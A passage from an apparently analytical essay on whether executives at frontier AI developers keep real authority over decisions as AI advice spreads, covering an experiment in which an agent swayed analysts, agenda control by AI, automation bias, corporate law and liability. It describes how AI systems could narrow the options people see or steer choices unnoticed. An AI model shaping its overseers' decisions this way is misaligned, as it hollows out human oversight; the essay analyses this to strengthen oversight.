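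The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. Herdagdelen and colleagues made the agent's leans stronger than usual to measure them, and they tested one task, one profession and one model. The cooperative was fictional, so nobody would suffer from a poor recommendation. A confident colleague might have swayed the analysts just as much, but no group had a human adviser who argued for one side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, but such a choice is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points.

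The agent may also have improved the work. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who didn't. Of the 50 who used it, 3 made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who didn't. The comparison is unreliable because the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average. But if executives see results like these, they will have good reasons to use such agents, and their decisions will then be subject to whatever influence the agents have.

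### Why a principal approves what she has not examined

Aghion and Tirole's model of a firm, from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), explains how someone with the full right to refuse proposals can end up approving most of them. In the model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent works for her. They must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither would choose one without knowing more about it.

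The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, he proposes his own favorite and she ratifies it, because she expects some benefit from it and none from doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

The agent therefore decides only when he is informed and the principal isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the principal is an executive and the agent is her company's AI systems, with e = 0.9. The table shows what happens if E falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

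| Who decides | Executive usually informed (E = 0.8) | Executive rarely informed (E = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| AI systems | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Nobody, so no project goes ahead | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The AI systems' share rises from 0.18 to 0.81, although the rules and contracts are the same in both columns and the executive keeps the formal right to refuse any proposal.

E might fall because the executive has less time or skill, but in the model she also chooses it by deciding how hard to work. She weighs the burden of extra work against what she would gain by knowing more. If she expects the agent's favorite project to give her a share α of what her own favorite would, her gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − αe. She therefore has less reason to look for herself when the agent is better informed or his interests are closer to hers.

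Suppose her favorite project is worth 1 and her effort reduces her payoff by E²/2. Her best choice is then E = 1 − αe. With e = 0.9, an executive who expects the AI's favorite to be worth 22% of her own picks E = 0.8, while one who trusts the AI completely (α = 1) picks E = 0.1. Growing trust can therefore account for the whole change in the table, without any laziness or deception.

If her trust is justified, she loses nothing she cares about, because the AI picks what she would have picked. Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows α, but an executive has to estimate it, mostly from the AI's record on smaller decisions with quick results. If α is actually 22% and she behaves as if it were 100%, her expected payoff net of effort falls by nearly half in this example, from 0.52 to 0.27.

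In the model, more capable AI raises e, which increases the AI's share directly and also gives the executive less reason to inform herself. An uninformed executive approves proposals because a project she doesn't understand is better on average than no project. When a close rival would gain ground if she did nothing, she would accept proposals she trusts less. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Frontier developers are already overloaded, since people there read only a tiny share of their agents' transcripts.

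The experiment suggests that the formula may even overstate the principal's control, because an adviser can persuade informed people too. In the model, an informed principal always follows her own judgment. But the agent persuaded most of the analysts, even though they had the data and the training, and some had already taken a side.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists have found that people sometimes rely too much on machine advice (automation bias) and sometimes reject it even when it is better than the alternative (algorithm aversion). If executives are prone to algorithm aversion, the deference scenario is less likely than you would expect from the 86% figure.

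Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from professionals who had what they needed to catch the error. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece that summarizes the older studies, reports that pilots in flight simulators made errors around 55% of the time in scenarios where they could have checked the automated system's faulty prompt. Skill may not help much. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without detection software, and the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it.

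In July 2026, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released five experiments with 3,132 people on the effects of wrong AI advice, according to TecnoAndroid. Participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. When an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions, they chose that option much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones barely reduced the effect. This counts against any objection that relies on incentives to make executives careful, though the participants were not executives and had far less at stake.

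The best-known evidence for algorithm aversion comes from an older paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In its five studies, participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

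These findings are consistent if the important difference is whether people see the errors. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed participants how the forecasts had turned out, while someone reading a mammogram doesn't learn that day whether she missed a cancer. Key decisions are more like reading mammograms, because their effects may take years to appear. Algorithm aversion should therefore make executives refuse more often after a visible failure, but have little effect when the AI's mistakes stay hidden.

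Aversion also isn't judgment, since an executive who rejects a proposal because a machine wrote it has examined it no more than one who accepts it for that reason. And aversion may be easy to overcome. In later studies, published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Executives can always amend what an AI proposes, so their formal authority may itself make them more comfortable following its proposals.

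### Control of the agenda

Executives can also lose a decision before anyone advises them on it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, and the mathematician Alvin Moon built a model of how groups of people lose control of their decisions to AI. They started from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, and looked at how many people and how many AI systems belong to the coalitions that can settle a question. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways in which control can pass to AI:

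- **Disenfranchisement:** an organization automates people out of a decision.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems in effect become members of the group that decides.
- **Agenda control:** AI casts no vote but shapes the options that people see.

A rule that only people may authorize key decisions would prevent the first two if everyone followed it, but it would not prevent agenda control. Suppose a developer's AI systems consider 40 plans for next year's computing power and present three. The executives debate them for a week and choose freely. If all three plans cut the budget for outside testing, the executives have cut that budget without ever discussing it. Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about options they never see.

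Even when every option is considered, the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose three executives must choose among research programs A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they first vote between two programs and then between the winner and the remaining program, the one held back for the final vote always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore pick the winner without hiding anything or lying. This works only when the group's preferences form such a cycle, but an assistant that has read all the executives' messages may be the first to notice it.

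Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have for decisions, and how far the AI's authority extends. The trend in overrides could be informative when an AI makes one recommendation at a time. It would show little about agenda control, because executives who reject two of the three plans they are given every time seem to be exercising plenty of judgment.

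### Second opinions and rival advisers

Defenders of human control can reply that executives decide under different conditions from the analysts, who had about an hour, one adviser and a fictional problem. A chief executive may face only ten or so key decisions a year, with real consequences, and she can spend weeks on each. She can also hire people to attack the proposal and ask other AI systems to assess it.

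In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these measures raise E, and they don't have to raise it to 1. With e = 0.9, the AI decides less than half the time once E is above about 0.44. An executive who forms her own well-informed view on half of the key decisions would have more real authority than her AI systems, and that is not an unrealistic demand on someone who is well paid and has a staff.

Boudreaux recommends setting out your own ideas before asking a model anything, which takes almost no effort. He does this because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. Herdagdelen and colleagues likewise propose asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own, and having agents argue for both options. But stating a preference first didn't protect the analysts very well, since 60% of the contrary arguments succeeded. A written opinion that colleagues have read might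 be harder to abandon.

Comparing rival AI advisers should help more, as long as they make different mistakes. If each of two advisers overlooks a given flaw 20% of the time, independently of the other, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. If they always overlook it together, both will miss it 20% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry that research teams could reach the same conclusions because their models have the same leanings. To get a second adviser, a developer would also have to show its most secret plans to a competitor's model or rely on an older model of its own. Even a rival adviser that is wrong can be useful, because if two systems disagree about how to measure a risk, the executive learns that someone chose the method.

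Second opinions are much less useful when they come from people who read the same summary. In the experiment, most of the agent's influence came through choices of method, made several steps before the recommendation. To catch similar influence, a second team would have to go back to the raw test results and decide for itself what to measure. That takes weeks and requires people who can still do the work without AI help. A developer in a close race will be short of time and may have stopped training such people. The executive must also want the second review, even though company law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice.

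The reply is therefore strongest for a few large decisions at a company that has time to wait. It applies less well to the many smaller choices that shape those decisions, and it gets weaker as a rival gets closer.

### Planting flawed proposals

Executives would be rubber-stamping a model's release if they approved it based on another model's safety tests that nobody had checked. To detect rubber-stamping, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that, for decisions reserved for people, developers mix deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents in with the real ones and count how many of the flawed ones people override. Similarly, US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

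No frontier developer appears to have published such a test of the people who authorize its key decisions. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the staff who read flagged transcripts, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The Herdagdelen experiment comes fairly close, but its analysts couldn't fail in the relevant sense because none of their options was wrong.

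A good test would need sound proposals as well as flawed ones, since an executive who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also vary who seems to have written them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied the apparent author in an education study, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They gave experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled the score as a person's or an AI's, and looked at how the experts corrected it. The same design, with proposals in place of scores, could show whether executives examine an AI's work less closely than a colleague's.

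The main difficulty with testing executives is that they make few key decisions. Someone who catches only 55% of flawed proposals still has about a one-in-twenty chance of catching five in a row, so a perfect score on five shows little. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that tests of this kind probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because they behave differently when they suspect a test. A developer could get more reliable results by testing the managers below the executives, who may approve dozens of experiments and code changes each month. These managers' approvals also determine much of what the executives later see.

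## Legal accountability: Delaware company law and the new AI statutes

The analysts in the Herdagdelen experiment had nothing at stake in the fictional farms, but an executive who approves a model's release can end up in court, where lawyers will ask what she knew and why she agreed. Skeptics expect that prospect to keep people in charge, reasoning that if the law holds named individuals responsible for a company's decisions, those individuals will insist on making the decisions themselves.

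Company law already determines who runs a corporation and when its leaders are personally liable for running it badly. Since 2025, lawmakers have added statutes specifically for AI developers.

### Who has to decide

Anthropic and the main OpenAI operating company are based in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their boards. The central provision is the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, under which a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Every director must be a natural person, so an AI system cannot sit on a board or vote. Only directors can serve on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so a board cannot make an AI its safety committee either. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) mentions that International Holding Company, in the United Arab Emirates, has an AI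 system observe its board, and in Delaware an AI could not formally do much more than that.

Delaware courts have also long held that directors may not delegate their core duties. If a board resolved to accept an AI's recommendation on every future release, a shareholder would have good grounds to challenge the resolution. But a board that accepted every recommendation one at a time would have passed no such resolution.

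The words "under the direction of" let a board delegate, as any large company must. Delaware law requires a board vote for a merger or a change to the company's charter, but not for a training run, a model release or a change in how the company monitors its agents. Unless the board reserves these decisions, executives can make them or delegate them further. Even a decision that reaches the board may get little attention, because section 141(f) lets directors act without meeting if all of them consent in writing or electronically, and sets no minimum time for reading what they approve.

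### When directors are liable for a bad decision

Courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions. Under the business judgment rule, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarizes it, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision served the company. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption, and showing a lack of care requires proof of gross negligence, which is far worse than an ordinary mistake.

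In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a shareholder won a suit against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. The directors had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. They had come close to rubber-stamping the sale, so the case supports the skeptics' view that courts can punish directors for rubber-stamping.

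The following year, however, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies now have one. The clause cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty, but a director who approves a proposal without understanding it usually commits neither, so she is unlikely to have to pay damages herself, though a lawsuit may still embarrass her.

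The duty of oversight is a greater concern for directors, because a breach counts as bad faith, which the clause does not cover. The Delaware Court of Chancery described this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case, after a health care company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious problems, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. The judge thought a claim for breach of this duty might be the hardest in company law for a shareholder to win.

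For two decades shareholders rarely got such a case past its opening stage. That began to change in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received positive tests for the bacteria over several years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. Boeing's managers had told the board about safety only when they chose to, and the court did not accept this as a system of board oversight.

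Like Blue Bell, a frontier developer depends on one kind of product, and the main danger of that product is well known. Its directors would be foolish not to have a committee that receives regular safety reports. The Boeing ruling also suggests that they should not let managers choose what they hear. To that extent the law protects the directors' real authority, because they need information to exercise it.

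It does not set a standard for the quality of that information, though, or require a person to have produced it. Suppose AI systems filter a developer's test results and no serious warning reaches the board. The directors have a reporting system and have ignored no warnings, so a shareholder would struggle to show bad faith. The directors would be in more legal danger if the filter let a warning through and they neglected it.

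Executives have a duty of oversight too. The Court of Chancery ruled in January 2023 that the former head of human resources at McDonald's could face a claim that he had ignored signs of sexual harassment there. The duty generally covers an executive's own area, and she must report serious warnings to those above her. At a developer, the head of safety would have this duty for model safety. But the McDonald's case ended without a trial. The court dismissed the claims against the directors, which left the board to decide whether the company should sue the executive, so the court dismissed the case against him as well.

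### Whether AI advice protects the people who follow it

Directors cannot test a model themselves, so it matters whose reports the law lets them rely on. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely on any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

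On a narrow reading, this list excludes AI advice. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a person, so a director who follows its recommendation on whether to release a model would have no statutory protection. On a wider reading, an AI's assessment becomes a company record once the company files it, or an officer's report once an officer presents it. The wider reading also fits the section's purpose of letting directors use expertise they lack. No Delaware court appears to have settled the question.

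For a developer the answer may matter less than it seems, because an executive can sign the AI's report and the directors can then rely on her. This is good for human control if she checks the report before signing it, and section 141(e) gives the directors some reason to make sure that she does. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), a note in an online law casebook, points out that reliance must be reasonable as well as in good faith, although directors need not verify every detail. In *Van Gorkom* the court refused to protect "blind" reliance. Directors would therefore be taking a risk if they knew that the executive signed everything unread, but they are in a better legal position if they have never asked, at least until something gives them cause to ask.

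Legal scholars disagree about how far existing company law can cover boards' use of AI. Katja Langenbucher, in a 2024 paper that Fagan cites, suggests that courts should apply different levels of scrutiny to different uses. A court might then examine a board that let an AI decide more closely than one that consulted an AI along with other advisers. Fagan expects directors' duties to matter less as management becomes automated. He argues that those duties govern discretion, and that managers have little discretion in a company that runs on computed decisions. They would resemble trustees, who look after property according to set terms.

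Fagan adds that no company has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody can compute in advance. That is especially true of frontier research. But if he is right that discretion is shrinking, legal accountability weakens as AI takes over more of the work, which is when the skeptics' argument most depends on it.

The law could also come to penalize people for ignoring AI. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A shareholder might one day make the same argument against a board that released a flawed model without consulting an AI system that would have found the flaw.

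She would face two obstacles. First, the tug owner was liable for ordinary negligence, while a Delaware director has to be grossly negligent to be liable. Second, the tugs' crews had failed to get information, whereas a director who reads an AI's recommendation and rejects it for a sensible reason has the full protection of the business judgment rule.

In practice, though, following the AI may feel safer to a director than overruling it. If she follows its advice and is wrong, she can produce the report she relied on, but if she overrules it and is wrong, the same report is evidence that she was warned. She should win a lawsuit either way, but most people would rather defend the first decision under oath. Once AI systems have a better record than the directors they advise, fear of being sued could make directors more willing to defer to the AI.

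### What the AI statutes reserve for people

Lawmakers could require a competent person to make key decisions, but none of the laws, bills and agreements in the table does so.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Closest it comes to reserving a key decision |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish how they review risks before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company |
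| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, but not yet applicable | People must be able to override "high-risk" systems, which do not include a developer's research agents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025, voluntary | Signatories assign responsibility for severe risks to specific managers and board members |
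| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | An independent board committee receives safety reports |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Federal officials gain emergency powers over AI |
| California's new recommendations | Published November 2026, would need legislation | The state could limit AI that designs its successor without human input |

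SB 53 is the most developed American law on frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The California Legislature also required developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters because many key decisions never affect the public directly. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and imminent threats to law enforcement within 24 hours (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

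A developer could comply with all of this while an AI wrote the risk assessment, a second AI reviewed it and an executive approved it in a minute, as long as the developer described the process accurately. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers may do more for real human authority than any other part of the law. A researcher who knows that the approvals are a formality can tell the authorities without going through the AI or the executives who rely on it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's new recommendations would extend this protection to contractors and former employees.

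New York's RAISE Act started out slightly closer to what skeptics need, before amendments brought it nearer to California's. The text the governor signed required developers to make senior staff responsible for complying with their safety plans. But a compliance officer makes sure the company follows its procedure, and need not decide on a release or have a view about it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out a detailed rule on human control. A high-risk system must allow people to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. The Act lists which uses are high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Once the rule takes effect, it would apply if a developer used AI to choose among candidates for a research post in Europe, but not if the same developer used AI to recommend the release of a new model.

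Article 14 also sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their face or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. No legislature seems to have proposed a similar rule for model releases, which would require two qualified people to examine the evidence separately and would be much harder to satisfy with just a signature.

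For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a separate code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, and assign responsibility within the company for overseeing and managing those risks. This makes it easier to establish afterwards who should have known about a danger, but the code does not specify how much that person may rely on an AI's judgment.

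The White House accord of September 2026 addresses similar issues but has no legal force. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its clauses, in which each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

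The board committee could still have legal consequences through the directors' duty of oversight. Directors who receive an auditor's report that the company's monitoring has failed, and then do nothing, have knowingly ignored a warning. A voluntary promise may therefore expose them to claims they would not otherwise face. The promise also gives directors a source of information outside the company, as long as the auditor doesn't rely mainly on summaries written by the company's own AI.

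The bills before Congress mostly concern the government's power over developers. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules largely do not require developers to disclose how much of their research and decision-making they have handed to AI. The harshest proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence and punish developers who break the ban with up to 20 years in prison, as Scripps News reported. An executive facing prison would want to know what her company was building, but the penalty would apply only to superintelligence itself, so she could approve everything leading up to it as casually as before.

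California's recommendations, which Governor Gavin Newsom's administration released on November 18, come closest to addressing control inside a company. They would have developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and would let officials limit recursive self-improvement. The recommendations are not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

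The state describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a law used that wording, a developer might avoid the limit by having a person choose the research question or approve the final design, even if that person knew little about the system. For the limit to protect real authority, lawmakers would have to specify what the person must do and understand.

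A stricter rule could be based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial law that since 2002 has required chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify personally that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report. Those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison. Many executives responded by having the managers below them certify their own parts of the accounts, which spread responsibility to people who knew the details. Similarly, before a model release, researchers could each sign for the part of the evidence they had examined. This would work only while the company still employed people able to examine it.

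### A release based on an AI-written safety assessment

Suppose that AI agents at a Delaware developer test a new model and conclude, in a 300-page safety assessment, that it cannot break into well-defended computer networks. The head of safety reads the ten-page summary, signs the assessment and presents it to the board's safety committee. The committee asks questions for an hour and approves the release. Six weeks later, copies of the model break into a hospital chain's systems. The agents had tested the model without the software tools that customers normally give it, and they mentioned this limitation only on page 212.

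**The company** is the easiest target, because neither the hospitals nor the state would need to show that any particular executive was at fault. The hospitals can sue for their losses, and under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company broke its own published framework. The company could also be penalized for a false statement about catastrophic risk based on the assessment, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A court would then have to consider whether it was reasonable to trust the agents.

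The directors would probably pay nothing. Shareholders might call them careless, but the business judgment rule and the clause in the charter make that claim hard to win. The directors can also argue that they relied on an officer's report, because the head of safety presented the assessment. A claim that they failed in their duty of oversight would be weak too, because they had a safety committee and it met. Their position would be much worse if the committee had known that the same agents' last two assessments were wrong, or that the head of safety read only summaries.

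**The head of safety** faces the most legal risk. Section 141(e) protects directors and committee members who rely on other people's reports, but not officers. Since 2022, a company's charter can excuse some senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not when the claim is brought on the company's behalf, as this one would be. She might still win, since reading a summary of work by agents with a good record may not amount to gross negligence. And her own board, which approved the same release, would normally decide whether to sue her.

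She could have protected herself by reading the whole assessment, asking an outside laboratory to repeat the main tests, or telling the committee which parts she had not checked. Any of these would also have improved the decision. The directors could have protected themselves more easily, with minutes showing that they met, received a signed report and asked sensible questions. An AI system could have drafted both the questions and the minutes.

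Fear of litigation probably makes executives more careful than Delaware's rules alone would, because most of them dread a subpoena, days of questioning and seeing their private messages in the newspapers, even if they expect to win. But what they fear is looking negligent, and a thick file can relieve that fear even if nobody has understood the tests. If the file contains an AI's warning that the leaders overruled, it makes things worse for them.

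### Slow courts and fast rivals

Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream made people ill in 2015, and the ruling that its directors might be liable came in 2019. Slow courts can still deter leaders who expect an eventual judgment. But nobody yet knows how a Delaware court would treat reliance on an AI's safety assessment, and the first ruling could also take four years. By then a developer would have approved many generations of models, and if capabilities grow fast, most of the important decisions will come before the law on them is clear.

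SB 53 has a better chance of keeping up because it requires reports within days. It also applies to every large developer covered by California law, so obeying it doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to its American rivals. A law that required people to make key decisions would have the same advantage over a voluntary promise, but it would not bind a competitor in China.

Delaware law does not require this of companies in a race. A director can reasonably believe that the company would lose its lead if it delayed a release by a month, and a court would accept that as a business reason for approving the release after an hour's discussion. The law also protects a board that chooses to delay. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits, a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Their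 boards could refuse an AI's recommendation on safety grounds, or insist on testing a model again without its help, and shareholders would have little chance of overturning the decision in court.

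## Liability: Knight Capital's trading loss and Anthropic's uninsurable risk

Directors who follow an AI's bad advice will rarely pay for it themselves, but their company often will. According to the objection from liability, that cost gives the company's leaders enough reason to pay for human checks on the AI.

This reasoning fails if a company finds a cheaper protection against expensive mistakes than human judgment, or if the worst mistakes would cost more than the company could pay. The stockbroker Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million one morning in 2012, is a good test of the first possibility. Anthropic described the second in its October 2026 prospectus.

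### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes the loss in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that program on. The old program originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the program.

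On August 1, Knight received 212 small orders that set off the old program, which filled them again and again. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second.

People at Knight were watching, but it didn't help much. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty program, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Just after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show limits, and the system that placed the orders wasn't connected to them. The technology team then tried to fix the fault while trading continued. They removed the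 new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old program on those servers too.

Knight bore nearly all of this cost itself, so no court could have given it a stronger financial incentive to prevent the accident. The SEC's penalty of $12 million was small next to the trading loss. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could fail in a similar way. A company can be entirely liable for a risk and still take no precautions because nobody there has thought of it.

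### The limits and the signature

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it looks mistaken or would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC (2013) described the Knight case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

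One of the SEC's complaints was that Knight's main tool for watching its risk "relied entirely on human monitoring". The SEC wanted limits that would stop the orders automatically, and it did not object to Knight's letting software trade. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note on the case, lists among the missing controls one that halts a system when it behaves abnormally. Accountability therefore led to automatic limits with a chief executive answerable for them, rather than putting people back in charge of individual trades.

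The SEC did want more human involvement at two other points. It said a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. This part of the case helps skeptics most, because releasing a model is more like installing new software than like buying a share.

The chief executive's certification is less encouraging. In March 2012, five months before the loss, he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he was supposed to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he hadn't noticed it. He had also received a report in which eight senior employees certified their own areas, with a similar error. All of them believed, wrongly, that Knight was complying. These certifications are meant to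 get information from the people who know the details to the person at the top, but here they only reassured him. The SEC's order was against the company, not him.

### Which of a developer's decisions resemble trades

Much of what AI agents do inside a frontier developer resembles trading, in that they take many small actions quickly, most of them harmless on their own. Liability should lead a developer to control these agents much as brokers control orders, with spending caps, restricted permissions and automatic shutdown. The case for automatic shutdown is strong, because OpenAI once needed two and a half hours to stop a run after a person had begun to investigate it, and Knight's entire loss took less than a third of that time.

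Key decisions leave more room for people. A chief executive can usually take days over a release, so speed alone doesn't rule her out. Her judgment is also harder to replace with a number. A broker can decide in advance that $2 million is too much for one account, but no one can write a comparable limit for whether a line of research is wise. A developer could set some limits, such as refusing to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability. But somebody still has to choose the test and the level, and if AI systems choose them, an automatic limit can hide those systems' influence without restricting it.

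Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, and the firm could count the damage in dollars. A decision to loosen the oversight of agents, by contrast, might do no visible harm for a year, and investigators might then be unable to trace the harm to that decision. Liability gives leaders little reason to be careful with a decision if no one will ever connect it to the damage.

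### The risk that insurers may not cover

Knight's loss was enormous for the firm, but someone could pay it. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that this might not be true of an AI catastrophe. Its original prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became available on October 26. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. The exposures it lists include misuse by outsiders and the models' own behavior.

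Companies have a reason to exaggerate risks in a prospectus, because shareholders find it hard to sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Companies going public commonly list many risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings cited by CBS News. But insurers' behavior supports this warning. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

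Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the average payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. An insurer with $100 million in reserve can cover the independent losses but not the simultaneous ones.

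Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which most businesses hold, with regulators in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few policies appear to contain the exclusions so far. Some insurers sell AI cover, but some of these policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. That exclusion would be awkward for a frontier developer. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of a model.

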